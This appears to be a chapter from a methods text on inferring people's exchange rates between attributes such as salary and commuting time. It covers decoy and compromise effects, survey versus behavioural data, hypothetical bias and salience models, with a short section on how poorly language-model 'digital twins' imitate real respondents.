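Huber and colleagues considered whether the decoy changes the weight of an attribute. A beer rated 40 stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which could make the better beer's 20-point advantage seem smaller. A decoy rated 30 stretches the range further, so it should then have raised the target's share more, but both kinds of decoy raised it by 13 points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% before. The difference was probably small because students remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so asking the same people twice may underestimate the effect.

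Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people choose the option they can best justify. On this account, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option gives people a reason to choose that option, even when they are unsure whether higher quality is worth the extra money. He asked 372 students to choose between a $1.90 beer rated 65 for quality and a $2.80 beer rated 75, a difference of 9 cents per point. Without a decoy, 69% chose the better beer. This was 77% when the set included a $3.10 beer that was no better than the $2.80 one, and 55% when it included a $2.20 beer that was no better than the $1.90 one. Depending on the decoy, an analyst would conclude that 77% or only 55% of students valued a point of quality at 9 cents or more. The effect was stronger among students who expected their class to evaluate their choices, as Simonson's explanation predicts.

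The same experiment established the compromise effect. On average, a product's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair received 26% of choices as an extreme option and 48% as the middle one. Another question described a third apartment that was unavailable, and the share choosing the apartment next to it still rose from 50% to 66%. Since nobody could choose the third apartment, it cannot have caused this shift by taking choices from the other two. Expecting to be evaluated made little difference to the compromise effect, which is some evidence against Simonson's explanation.

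Earlier questions can have similar effects. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) credits Simonson and Tversky (1992) with showing that the tradeoff between price and quality in one set of options influences people's choices from the next. Someone who has just considered jobs that cost $200 in salary for each minute saved may see B, at $100 a minute, as a bargain.

### The dispute over robustness

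In 2014 two research groups questioned whether the attraction effect occurs outside tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that pictures and other perceptual information do not support the comparisons that produce it. The effect did not appear in their study when people saw photographs of apples and oranges with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy, or when pie charts replaced the numbers. Yang and Lynn independently reported failures with images and verbal descriptions, including a choice between Coca-Cola and Sprite in which the decoys were lesser-known soft drinks.

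Huber and colleagues replied that the effect can occur only if people notice that the target beats the decoy, and Simonson made a similar argument. A brand name, for example, does not establish that one cola is better than another. They also argued that a decoy should not be something nobody would ever want, such as a rotten apple. Lang adds that neither group of critics had participants pay for what they chose, so their studies were only partly realistic. These objections are fair for some of the scenarios, but making them means conceding that the effect needs rather particular conditions. The critics' conclusion is still not very reassuring for an analyst, because surveys that measure tradeoffs usually describe options in numbers, and both sides expect the effect to occur there.

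Even numerical tables have given inconsistent results. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews a series of studies in which researchers changed only whether the options were in the rows or the columns of a table. When each option had its own row, the attraction and compromise effects appeared and the similarity effect reversed. When each option had its own column, the attraction effect was weak or absent, the compromise effect reversed, and the similarity effect appeared.

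Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested such claims on a much larger scale, after a journal had accepted their design. They recruited 2,293 people online, of whom about 2,000 chose from sets of three consumer products. They combined two table layouts, two formats (numbers or bar graphs) and all six orders of target, competitor and decoy, which made 24 conditions. The attraction effect was statistically significant in 23 conditions, and in the other it was in the same direction but not significant. People chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

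Swapping rows and columns made no overall difference, contrary to the earlier studies. The order of the options did, with the strongest effect when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last, and the weakest when the competitor stood between the other two. Bar graphs produced a smaller effect than numbers, but they still show each attribute separately and precisely, so we can't learn much from the experiment about photographs or tastes. The effect was also larger for two products that Hasan and colleagues chose because they had produced strong effects in an earlier study. Published estimates based on such products are probably too high for options that an analyst picks for other reasons.

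Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects reliably changed the share of one option relative to another, but attraction and compromise only weakly changed the absolute share of the option they favour. This matters for theory because an absolute gain violates regularity, whereas a relative gain could arise if the new option took its choices mainly from the competitor. The weak absolute effects are less reassuring for analysts, who infer exchange rates from relative shares. Cai and Pleskac also found that nearly all the studies used one very specific arrangement of options, so the size of the effects in ordinary surveys, where options vary much more freely, is still uncertain.

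### Units, experience and time

The results may be inconsistent partly because of the units in which attributes are shown. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, asked people to choose between laptops. Some saw processor speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes, while others saw both as ratings out of 10. In two experiments with 954 participants in total, the attraction and compromise effects were robust with different units and mostly absent with a common scale. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a common scale leads people to compare one laptop's speed with another's memory, and that these comparisons offset the ones that favour the target.

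This suggests the easy remedy of rating every attribute on the same scale, but doing so is of limited use for measuring exchange rates. If a survey rates salaries and commutes out of 10, a person's choices show how many commuting points she would give up for a salary point. Converting that into dollars per minute requires knowing what she thinks a point stands for. The ratings may also change the weights by making a point on one attribute look equivalent to a point on the other.

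Context effects can persist even after people learn what they want. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested this with online workers who chose between small counting jobs, such as counting shapes on four screens of 12 objects, three screens of 16 or two screens of 24. In some parts of the experiment, workers then had to do the job they had chosen, which taught them how much they minded crowded screens compared with additional ones. After this experience, context effects still occurred but were reversed, so decoys made the target less popular. The reversal also appeared in a further experiment with consumer products and gambles. An analyst therefore can't correct for a decoy by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the effect may differ.

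Giving people more time to decide has also had mixed results. The studies that Spektor and colleagues review generally found stronger attraction and compromise effects when people had longer. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) gave participants a reason to choose quickly but let them revise their choice. Participants were trying to choose the option with the highest objective value. They disproportionately favoured the target in the first seconds, then revised their choices until the attraction effect was much smaller or had disappeared. The effect persisted only when the options were equally good.

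The two findings may be compatible. Participants in Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiments could work out which option was worth most, whereas someone comparing jobs has no correct answer to work out. Letting respondents revise their answers takes little effort and seems sensible, but the exception for equally good options is awkward because choices between nearly equal options are the ones that narrow down an exchange rate, as the earlier table of salaries showed. A well-designed survey will include many of them.

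### Evidence from wine purchases

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain's loyalty-card records for August to October 2019. They measured quality by average customer ratings on the wine app Vivino and identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. They then compared how often shoppers bought each wine in a pair when different wines surrounded it.

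The records list what people bought but not what was on the shelf. Devine and colleagues therefore assumed that all the wines bought in the same store on the same day had been available to every shopper there. They kept sets of 5 to 20 wines and averaged the price and quality of the wines outside the pair. They classified either wine in the pair as dominating the set if it was both cheaper and better than that average.

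Shoppers favoured the dominating wine, but the shift was only about 1%. It was close to zero among frequent wine buyers and larger among infrequent ones. In the regression, the log-odds changed by 0.08 when the cheaper wine dominated and 0.04 when the more expensive one did. Changes of that size would move the exchange rate in the job example by $4 and $2 per minute, compared with about $20 for the effect that Hasan and colleagues measured. Devine and colleagues cite a field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect.

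The small shift may understate how much decoys affect shoppers, because errors like those in the inferred sets often hide part of a real effect. The sets omit any wine that nobody bought that day, even though the most obviously inferior wines are the purest decoys. They also count a wine that sold out at noon as available to evening shoppers. Many people probably looked at only a few bottles, and they may not have known the Vivino ratings, so they could have missed that one wine was better value than another.

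Other errors could make an effect appear where there is none. The chain did not assign wines to stores at random, and a store's range may reflect what its customers already like. The sets are inferred from purchases, so a change in local tastes could alter both the set and the choice within the pair. Devine and colleagues controlled for the size of the set, its average price and quality, and whether it was a weekend, but they could not rule this out. To measure the size of the effect in shops, researchers would have to vary the range themselves and record what was on the shelves.

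### Designing the sets

Pairs are the better default when an analyst wants an exchange rate that he can apply in many settings, because they contain no decoy, middle option or near-copy. However, he needs to ask more questions. Earlier questions also still influence later answers, so he should randomise the order of the pairs and include some that imply rates well above the one he expects and some that imply rates well below it.

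Larger sets are better for predicting choices from a list, such as job search results. The sets should resemble the real list, including its inferior options, because these may affect the real choice too. If the analyst wants to estimate an exchange rate from such sets, they should vary the third option deliberately. For each pair of jobs, a random half of the respondents would see a decoy that favours A, and the other half would see one that favours B.

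If the two decoys are equally strong, their effects cancel in the average of the log-odds. In Simonson's data, averaging the log-odds from the two decoy conditions gives the better beer a 69% share, the same as without a decoy. For a pair of cars in the same experiment, the average gives one car 57%, compared with 61% without a decoy. The method fails if most of the inferior jobs happen to resemble B, and collecting more answers will not help.

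Surveys often include an obviously inferior option to catch careless respondents. It is safer to put this option in separate questions that the analyst leaves out of the estimate. Hayes and colleagues used questions in which one option beat both others, which test attention without favouring either side of a tradeoff. Many surveys also let respondents choose none of the options. According to Lang, allowing this tends to weaken the compromise effect, but the evidence on the attraction effect is contradictory.

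To detect a context effect, the analyst compares the odds of B over A between respondents who saw different third options. Hayes and colleagues summarise the comparison with a relative share:

Relative share of the target = ½ × [T_A / (T_A + C_A) + T_B / (T_B + C_B)]

T_A and C_A are the numbers of people who chose the target and the competitor when the third option favoured A, and T_B and C_B are the corresponding numbers when it favoured B. A value above 0.5 indicates an attraction or compromise effect, and a value below 0.5 indicates a reversed effect.

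Pooling the counts instead can suggest a context effect where there is none. Suppose 70% of people prefer B to A whatever else is on offer. If the third job favours B and nobody chooses it, 100 people split 70 to 30 between B and A. If the third job favours A and half of another 100 people choose it, the rest split 35 to 15. Pooling gives 85 choices of the target and 65 of the competitor, so the target's share is 57%. The formula gives (30% + 70%) / 2, or 50%, which correctly indicates no effect.

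In a survey with many different sets, the analyst can add context variables to the logit model. Simonson used one that equals 1 if an option dominates another in its set and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient was 1.17 for students whose answers were confidential, so dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds by about 3.2. A similar variable for the middle option had a coefficient of 0.63, which multiplied the odds by 1.9. These variables treat the effect as a bonus for one option. If the decoy instead changes how much salary counts, the analyst has to let the salary weight differ between sets.

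Small effects take many choices to detect. Hasan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 choices in each condition to be 95% sure of detecting a target share of 58%, after allowing for 24 separate tests. For a share of 51%, which is closer to the shift in the wine data, even a single test would need more than 30,000 choices. A survey of a few hundred people can therefore detect a decoy effect that moves the inferred rate from $120 to $141, but not one that moves it to $122.

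## Choosing between observed behaviour and survey answers

A survey lets an analyst choose which questions to ask and which options to show. Data on past purchases, travel and job choices do not give the analyst this control, but they record decisions that people had to live with. Observed behaviour (revealed preferences) and survey answers (stated preferences) often imply different exchange rates for what looks like the same tradeoff.

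### Purchases, journeys and wages

Purchase records show what each shopper bought and at what price. The analyst fits a choice model such as the logit rule, then divides an attribute's weight by the price weight to get the attribute's value in money. He must assume he knows which products the shopper considered, and that price is unrelated to any desirable feature missing from his data. Suppose expensive child car seats are more comfortable as well as safer, and he has no measure of comfort. Parents who pay extra for comfort will seem less sensitive to price than they are. His estimate of the price weight will then be too small, and since he divides by it, he may put too high a value on safety.

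The travel cost method applies the same idea to places that charge no entrance fee. Suppose a family drives past a murky lake to swim in a clear one, which adds $4 in fuel and 40 minutes of driving. Clear water is worth at least $12 a visit to them if an hour of their time is worth $12, and at least $20 if an hour is worth $24. The analyst therefore needs to know how the family trades time for money before estimating how it trades money for clear water. The analyst must also assume that the trip had no other purpose and that the family didn't enjoy the drive itself.

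Wages can reveal how workers trade money against danger. Suppose accidents kill 2 in 100,000 workers a year in one warehouse job and 12 in 100,000 in another, which pays $1,200 a year more. The extra risk is 1 in 10,000, so the exchange rate is

$1,200 ÷ 0.0001 = $12 million per death avoided

Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers took the riskier job, together they would earn $12 million more each year, and on average one more of them would die. Someone who takes the riskier job values her safety at no more than this rate, and someone who turns it down values hers at no less. This doesn't mean that anyone would accept death for $12 million. In practice, analysts estimate how wages rise with the death rate in an occupation, using data on thousands of workers and adjusting for education, experience and other differences.

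The result depends on what the analyst assumes about the jobs and the workers' beliefs. If the riskier warehouse is also noisier, and $400 of the premium compensates for the noise, the rate falls to $8 million. If the warehouses are equally noisy but workers believe the extra risk is 2 in 10,000, they have accepted $1,200 for what they believed was twice the risk, and their exchange rate is $6 million.

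A major advantage of observed behaviour is that people bear the consequences of careless decisions. They also decide in their usual surroundings, with the advice and habits they normally rely on. But the analyst seldom knows which options they turned down. Cullen and colleagues could see the job offers that workers received, while Devine and colleagues had to guess which wines were on the shelf. Attributes also tend to be correlated in markets, as risk and noise are in the warehouses, and a larger sample doesn't help separate their effects if it includes no quiet, dangerous warehouses.

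People may also overlook an attribute they care about. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, cite a field experiment in which demand fell by 8% when the displayed prices included tax, which shoppers had owed all along. An analyst who inferred preferences from their earlier purchases would have concluded that they minded losing a dollar in tax less than losing a dollar in price, when many had probably not thought about the tax. Constraints cause a similar problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job because nobody else will hire her has not shown how she weighs danger against pay.

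### Contingent valuation, choice experiments and conjoint surveys

In contingent valuation, respondents read about a change and either state the most they would pay for it or say whether they would pay a given amount. If half of them would pay at least $300 a year to reduce their risk of dying on the road by 1 in 10,000, the median value is $3 million per death avoided. Stating an amount is a matching task and answering yes or no is a choice, so the differences between matching and choice matter here too. The analyst must assume that respondents believe the programme would work and that they answer as they would act.

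Discrete choice experiments describe several options by their attributes, such as a medicine's price, effectiveness and side effects, and ask respondents which one they would take. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) reports that these experiments are the most common way to quantify the preferences of patients, the public and health professionals. The analyst fits a choice model and takes the ratio of two weights, as with data on purchases, but must assume that respondents consider the attributes listed and don't infer others, for instance by supposing that a cheap medicine must be badly made.

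Conjoint surveys come from marketing and work in much the same way, though some ask for ratings. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, explain how they yield a value for a whole product. The analyst looks for the highest price p that satisfies

u(features) + u(p) ≥ u(no purchase)

where u is the utility he has estimated from the person's choices. If a phone's features contribute 3 units, buying nothing is worth 1 unit, and every $100 of price takes away half a unit, she would pay up to $400.

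Political scientists usually report the average effect of an attribute on the probability that people choose an option. Some researchers also report importance shares, which Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026), in *What Catches the Eye?*, calculated by dividing the range of preference within each attribute by the sum of the ranges. These shares depend on the values included in the survey as well as on the weights, though they are easy to mistake for weights. With the job weights used earlier (0.5 per thousand dollars and 0.06 per minute), salaries from $44,000 to $54,000 span 5 units of preference and commutes from 0 to 100 minutes span 6, so salary has a 45% share. If the survey included only salaries from $46,000 to $50,000, salary's share would fall to 25%, although the exchange rate would still be $120 per minute.

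Analysts invent the options in a survey, so they can separate attributes that always come together in real jobs, for example by describing a quiet, dangerous warehouse and a noisy, safe one. They can also ask about goods for which there may be no behaviour to observe, such as a vaccine that nobody has made yet or a wetland that few people will ever visit.

Respondents also have little basis for valuing unfamiliar goods, and their answers can be insensitive to quantity. Suppose they would pay $300 a year to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, but only $400 to cut it by 5 in 10,000. The first answer implies $3 million per death avoided and the second $800,000, so the analyst could change the estimate greatly by changing the size of the risk reduction. Limited income could justify some decline in the value per death avoided, but $400 a year is too small a part of most incomes to explain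 this one. Analysts commonly check for this problem by asking different respondents about different quantities.

Respondents to choice experiments may also ignore some attributes. Suppose half of a group has the job weights above and the other half looks only at commuting time. An analyst who fits a single pair of weights might get a salary weight of about 0.25, and would value a minute of daily commuting at $240 instead of $120. The analyst can ask respondents which attributes they ignored, or fit a model in which some of them have a salary weight of zero. Neither method shows why a respondent ignored an attribute. Someone who disregards salary because the table has too many rows will pay attention to it when she gets a real offer, whereas someone with a large inheritance may not.

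### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the transaction is real. To measure it, researchers need a real transaction in which people do best by being honest. In one procedure, a participant states the most she would pay for a mug, say $8, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is $5, she buys the mug for $5, and if it is $9, she doesn't buy it. Her answer affects whether she buys the mug but not the price, so she has no reason to overstate or understate the most she would pay.

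Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real values for consumer goods, and found that the hypothetical values were 21% higher on average. The excess was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods. It was also about 10 percentage points larger for indirect methods, such as conjoint surveys, than for direct questions about price. Textbooks on pricing nevertheless recommend indirect methods, on the grounds that choosing between products resembles shopping, unlike being asked for a price.

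Penn and Hu's broader meta-analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), found that using a choice experiment helped to reduce the bias. The difference may come from the goods studied. Most people can say what they would pay for a bar of chocolate, but hardly anyone has practice pricing a wetland, so choosing between options may help them more there. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, cites an estimate that stated values are on average three times as high as real ones. Dividing every survey answer by 1.21 is therefore not a reliable correction.

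A uniform overstatement of dollar values would affect only the tradeoffs that involve money. If a worker's stated dollar values are all 21% too high, the analyst will value a daily minute of commuting at $145 instead of $120, but will still correctly infer how many extra minutes she would travel for a quieter office. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that the usual measures of hypothetical bias do not identify the bias that matters in most modern experiments. To infer tradeoffs, the analyst needs to know whether changing an attribute has the same effect under hypothetical and real stakes, which a difference in average willingness to pay doesn't show.

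The most popular remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu found that such scripts helped, as did asking people afterwards how certain they were and telling them that the survey could have consequences. Xhakollari and colleagues are less sure. Of the 12 choice experiments they examined that had tested a script and made its wording available, only three found it clearly effective. As the review describes them, those three compared surveys with and without a script, so they show that the warning lowered people's answers but not that it made them accurate. In one study of apples that included real purchases, the script significantly reduced only one of the stated values and did not remove the bias.

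### Checking survey tradeoffs against Swiss referendums

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot which foreign residents would become citizens. A leaflet told them each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and other attributes. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tests survey answers against these votes. Because the leaflets contained the information that voters had about the applicants, the researchers could estimate how much each attribute had mattered, which is rarely possible with real decisions. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, presenting the same attributes in five formats.

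In the referendums, origin mattered far more than any other attribute. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar Dutch applicants. The best survey format showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each one. Across 21 effects, its estimates differed from the referendum results by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most. Many of those effects were close to zero in the referendums, so the small average error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. But the survey also reproduced the penalty for origin almost exactly, even though respondents had an obvious reason to hide it and the survey took place more than ten years later.

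The other formats did less well. A paragraph about a single applicant, the format most like the real leaflets, produced no statistically significant effect of origin. In that format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the side-by-side table, so many were probably not reading closely. Respondents who had to choose one of two applicants showed the penalty for origin, but this format overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. An analyst who calculated an exchange rate from their answers would conclude that Swiss birth could make up for Turkish origin, when it had made little difference to real voters. This format's average error was 4 points, so even a small average error can accompany a badly wrong exchange rate.

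The study also supports using surveys to estimate tradeoffs more than overall levels, such as the rejection rate. Answers to the side-by-side table implied that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37%. Accuracy also depended on who took the survey. When students and staff at a university in Zurich completed the forced-choice version, their answers implied no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav origin, and the largest error was 28 points.

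In other comparisons, survey answers have matched behaviour less well. Fu and Li cite research by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo in Brazil, where voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey experiment but did not punish their own mayor when they received the same information about them. The real voters presumably also considered things the survey left out, such as the mayor's party and record.

### Attention and salience in conjoint tables

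Fu and Li develop this into a general argument about conjoint surveys. In their model, people's attribute weights add up to 1. A survey can include only some of the attributes that people consider in real life, so the total weight gets divided among fewer of them. If the survey includes k attributes, with real-world weights α₁ to αₖ, each effect becomes larger by a factor of

1 / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ)

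Suppose salary and commuting time together have 40% of the weight when people choose real jobs. In a survey with only these two attributes, the effect of each will be 2.5 times as large. Since both effects grow by the same factor, this alone doesn't change the exchange rate between salary and commuting time.

An attribute's weight can change with its salience, the degree to which it draws attention. Fu and Li use a theory by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which an attribute stands out when an option's level is far from the average of the options shown, and people discount the attributes that stand out less. Suppose a person's weights are 0.45 for salary and 0.55 for commuting time, and she discounts the less salient one by 30%. When salary stands out, the weight on commuting falls to 0.385. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.54 for salary and 0.46 for commuting, so salary now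 outweighs commuting. Randomly generated survey tables often contain contrasts that are rare in real life, so the attribute that stands out in the survey may not be the one that stands out in an actual job search.

Fu and Li could not observe everything that people consider outside a survey, so they tested whether an attribute's effect shrinks as a survey includes more attributes. Across 67 earlier experiments on political candidates, the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when respondents saw more attributes. In their own experiment with 1,200 Americans, the effect was 0.15 when respondents saw only gender and age, 0.03 with six attributes and −0.08 with eight. They also reanalysed a survey about hotel rooms in which the number of attributes ranged from 4 to 22. The view and the internet connection kept their effects throughout, but the effects of minor attributes such as the pillows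 changed sign.

The evidence that the number of attributes matters is fairly good. The reversals are less convincing, because few of the hotel estimates were statistically significant, and an effect close to zero will often change sign by chance. Respondents may also skip rows in a long table, which would shrink the effects without any change in salience. None of these tests used real behaviour. Fu and Li say the Swiss study succeeded because its respondents saw the same attributes as the voters. They advise researchers to find out beforehand which attributes people consider in real life, to include only those, and to use realistic combinations.

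### Language models as stand-in respondents

Some companies now sell simulated survey answers from "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the person's answers and the twin's was only 0.20.

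One of the studies tested context effects. The 501 participants and their digital twins each chose between printers, televisions or phone plans, once from a pair and twice from sets of three. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that the model could not have seen them in its training data. Decoys produced the attraction effect in people but had no significant effect on the twins. Neither group showed the compromise effect, and the twins showed a significant reversal of it.

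The twins also chose the target option far more often than people did overall. This is more worrying for an analyst who wants exchange rates, because the twins seem to have traded price against quality differently from the start. It may also have left little room for a decoy to make the target more popular. In a separate study on sharing news articles, people cared mainly about the headline, while the twins relied just as much on the number of likes and gave far more weight to the article's political leaning.

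Twins can look better on well-known experiments. They showed a strong default effect in a classic question about organ donation, although the human participants showed none. In a newer question about green energy, people showed a default effect but the twins did not. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published organ donation result. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had a correlation above 0.23. Newer models may do better, but the twins were often too well informed and too rational, and greater ability would not obviously fix that. For now, simulated answers are useful for finding confusing questions before a survey begins, but not for estimating the weights.

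### Combining behaviour and surveys

An analyst who has both kinds of data can estimate one set of weights from them. People may choose more or less consistently in a survey than in real life, so he gives the survey its own scale:

V_real = a x₁ + b x₂

V_survey = μ (a x₁ + b x₂)

The exchange rate a/b does not depend on μ. Real job choices might give weights of 0.5 per thousand dollars and 0.06 per minute, and survey choices might give 1.0 and 0.12. Both imply $120 per minute, and μ is 2. If the survey gave 0.8 and 0.12 instead, it would imply $150 per minute, and no value of μ could reconcile the two. The analyst can test whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce and, if it is, should let the salary weight differ between the sources.

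Combining the two sources is most useful when each supplies what the other lacks. The warehouse wages alone could not show how much of the $1,200 premium was for danger and how much was for noise. Suppose respondents to a choice experiment consider the extra noise half as bad as the extra risk. Danger then accounts for $800 of the premium, which gives $8 million per death avoided. The survey supplies only the ratio of danger to noise, which a uniform hypothetical bias would not affect, and actual wages supply the value in money. The analyst still has to assume that people compare danger with noise the same way in a survey as they do at work.

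### Which source for which tradeoff

| Tradeoff | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Price against features of products already on sale | Purchases | Which products shoppers saw, and whether they knew the features |
| Travel time against scenery or clean water | Journeys | Other reasons for the trip, and the value of time |
| Pay against danger at work | Wages, with a survey to separate danger from other conditions | Whether workers know the risk and have other offers |
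| Protection against side effects in a new vaccine | Choice experiment | Ignored attributes, and the number of attributes |
| Taxes against a wetland that few people visit | Contingent valuation | Whether stated values rise with the size of the wetland |

When the two sources disagree, the direction of the gap can rule out some explanations. In the examples above, the warehouse wages imply $12 million per death avoided and the road-safety survey $3 million. The usual hypothetical bias cannot explain this gap, because it would have raised the survey figure. The wages may include compensation for noise, or workers may think the job is more dangerous than it is. Survey respondents may have paid little attention to the size of the risk, which the analyst can test by offering other respondents a larger reduction.

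Both figures could also be right. Warehouse workers and survey respondents may be different kinds of people, and accepting money to face a danger is not the same decision as paying to reduce one. The analyst can check this by surveying the warehouse workers about the risks and wages in their own jobs. If they still give a much lower value than their job choices imply, and they know the risks and had other offers, their weights probably depend on the setting. Which of the two values a safety regulator should use then depends on which weights count as the workers' own, and the analyst cannot answer that by collecting more data.

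## Choosing a model of how weights vary

An analyst who finds different exchange rates in different settings can give each setting its own weights, but this does not help him predict choices in a setting he has not observed. To predict those choices, he needs a model of how the weights depend on the options. Contingent weighting describes how weights change between tasks, such as choice and matching. There are more models of how weights change between sets of options, and some of them make opposite predictions about the same jobs.

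### Rules without exchange rates

Some people may not trade attributes off at all. Under a lexicographic rule, a person looks at her most important attribute first and consults the next one only to break a tie. She prefers x to y if

x₁ > y₁, or x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂

If a job seeker puts commuting time first, she will take a job with a 20-minute commute over one with a 21-minute commute, whatever the salaries. An analyst who fits additive weights to her choices will estimate a higher salary value for each minute of commuting every time he widens the salary gaps in his questions, because no gap is large enough to change her choice.

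Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) has the person consider attributes in a random order. At each step, she picks a feature that some of the remaining options have and others lack, such as a commute under 30 minutes, with probability proportional to its weight. She drops every option that lacks the feature and repeats the process until one option is left. Suppose a short commute has weight 2 and a high salary has weight 1. She chooses job B, which has the 20-minute commute, over job A two thirds of the time. If a near-copy of B joins the list, A still gets about a third of her choices, while B and the copy share the rest, so the odds of B over A fall from 2 to about 1. The model therefore produces the similarity effect with fixed weights. It cannot explain how a decoy raises the target's share of choices, because adding an option never increases another option's share under this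 rule.

### Salience and two bottles of wine

Salience theory, which Fu and Li applied to conjoint tables, assumes that people do trade attributes off but discount the ones that stand out less. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, compare an option's level a with the average level ā in the choice set. One of their formulas is

salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

A given distance from the average matters less when all the levels are high, so a $10 price difference is more noticeable between cheap products than between expensive ones.

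Their main example is a customer choosing between a French wine with a quality of 30 and an Australian wine with a quality of 20. Each point of quality is worth $1 to her when nothing distorts her judgement. The wines cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and $60 and $50 in a restaurant. Suppose she halves the weight of each wine's less salient attribute. The table compares the resulting values with quality minus price, which is the value under fixed equal weights.

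| Wine | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value, fixed weights | Value, salience weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, shop | $20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 10 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Australian, shop | $10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| French, restaurant | $60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −30 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Australian, restaurant | $50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −30 | 20 − 25 = −5 |

With fixed weights, she is indifferent between the two wines in both places. With salience weights, she buys the Australian wine in the shop, where price stands out, and the French wine in the restaurant, where quality stands out. The example assumes she buys one of the two, because with fixed weights neither is worth its restaurant price.

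An analyst could measure her exchange rate by varying the price of the French wine until she switches. In the shop she would switch at $15, which is $5 more than the Australian wine for 10 more points of quality. In the restaurant she would switch at $70, which is $20 more for the same 10 points. He would infer that a point of quality is worth $0.50 to her in the shop and $2 in the restaurant, although its undistorted value is $1 in both places.

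The original model multiplies the weight of the salient attribute by 2/(1 + δ) and the other by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value means a stronger distortion. Halving the weight of the non-salient attribute corresponds to a δ of 0.5, and the shared factor 2/(1 + δ) does not change her choices here. As δ approaches 0, only the salient attribute counts. Her choices are then almost lexicographic, except that which attribute comes first depends on the other options.

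Different attributes can be salient for different options in the same set. If the shop adds a third wine with a quality of 30 and a price of $30, the average price rises to $20, which is what the French wine costs. Its price no longer stands out but its quality still does, so its value rises to 20. Price remains salient for the Australian wine, whose value stays at 0. The theory explains the attraction effect, but it implies that decoys will mostly help the better and more expensive option. Bordalo and colleagues cite a survey of experiments by Heath and Chatterjee that found this asymmetry, but Simonson's beers fit the prediction poorly because the decoy for the cheaper beer had the larger effect.

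In a later review, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, write the value of an option as

V = w₁π₁a₁ + w₂π₂a₂ + … + wₙπₙaₙ

where each π is an undistorted weight and each w is a distortion caused by attention. Besides contrast with other options, they allow for surprise and prominence. An unexpectedly high price attracts attention even if every wine on the list costs the same amount extra. So the customer should be insensitive to price differences in a restaurant that she knows is expensive, and sensitive to them in one that turns out to be expensive. They report that an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues supported this prediction. To apply the theory, an analyst has to know what prices people expected as well as what they saw.

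### Focusing and relative thinking

Two simpler theories make an attribute's weight depend only on its range, the gap between the best and worst levels in the set:

V(x) = w(Δ₁)u₁(x₁) + w(Δ₂)u₂(x₂) + … + w(Δₙ)uₙ(xₙ)

Each u is the undistorted value of an attribute level, Δ is the range of those values, and w is a weighting function. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's theory of focusing, w rises with the range because people focus on the attributes where options differ most. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) assumes that w falls as the range grows, because a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range. In their example, a $5,000 difference in salary probably seems larger when the jobs on offer pay between $108,000 and $113,000 than when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000.

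Suppose a third employer offers $30,000 with a 60-minute commute. Nobody would take that job over A or B, but it widens the salary range from $4,000 to $20,000. If focusing raises the salary weight by a quarter, the exchange rate falls from $120 to $96 per daily minute and the person switches from B to A. If relative thinking lowers the salary weight by a fifth, the rate rises to $150.

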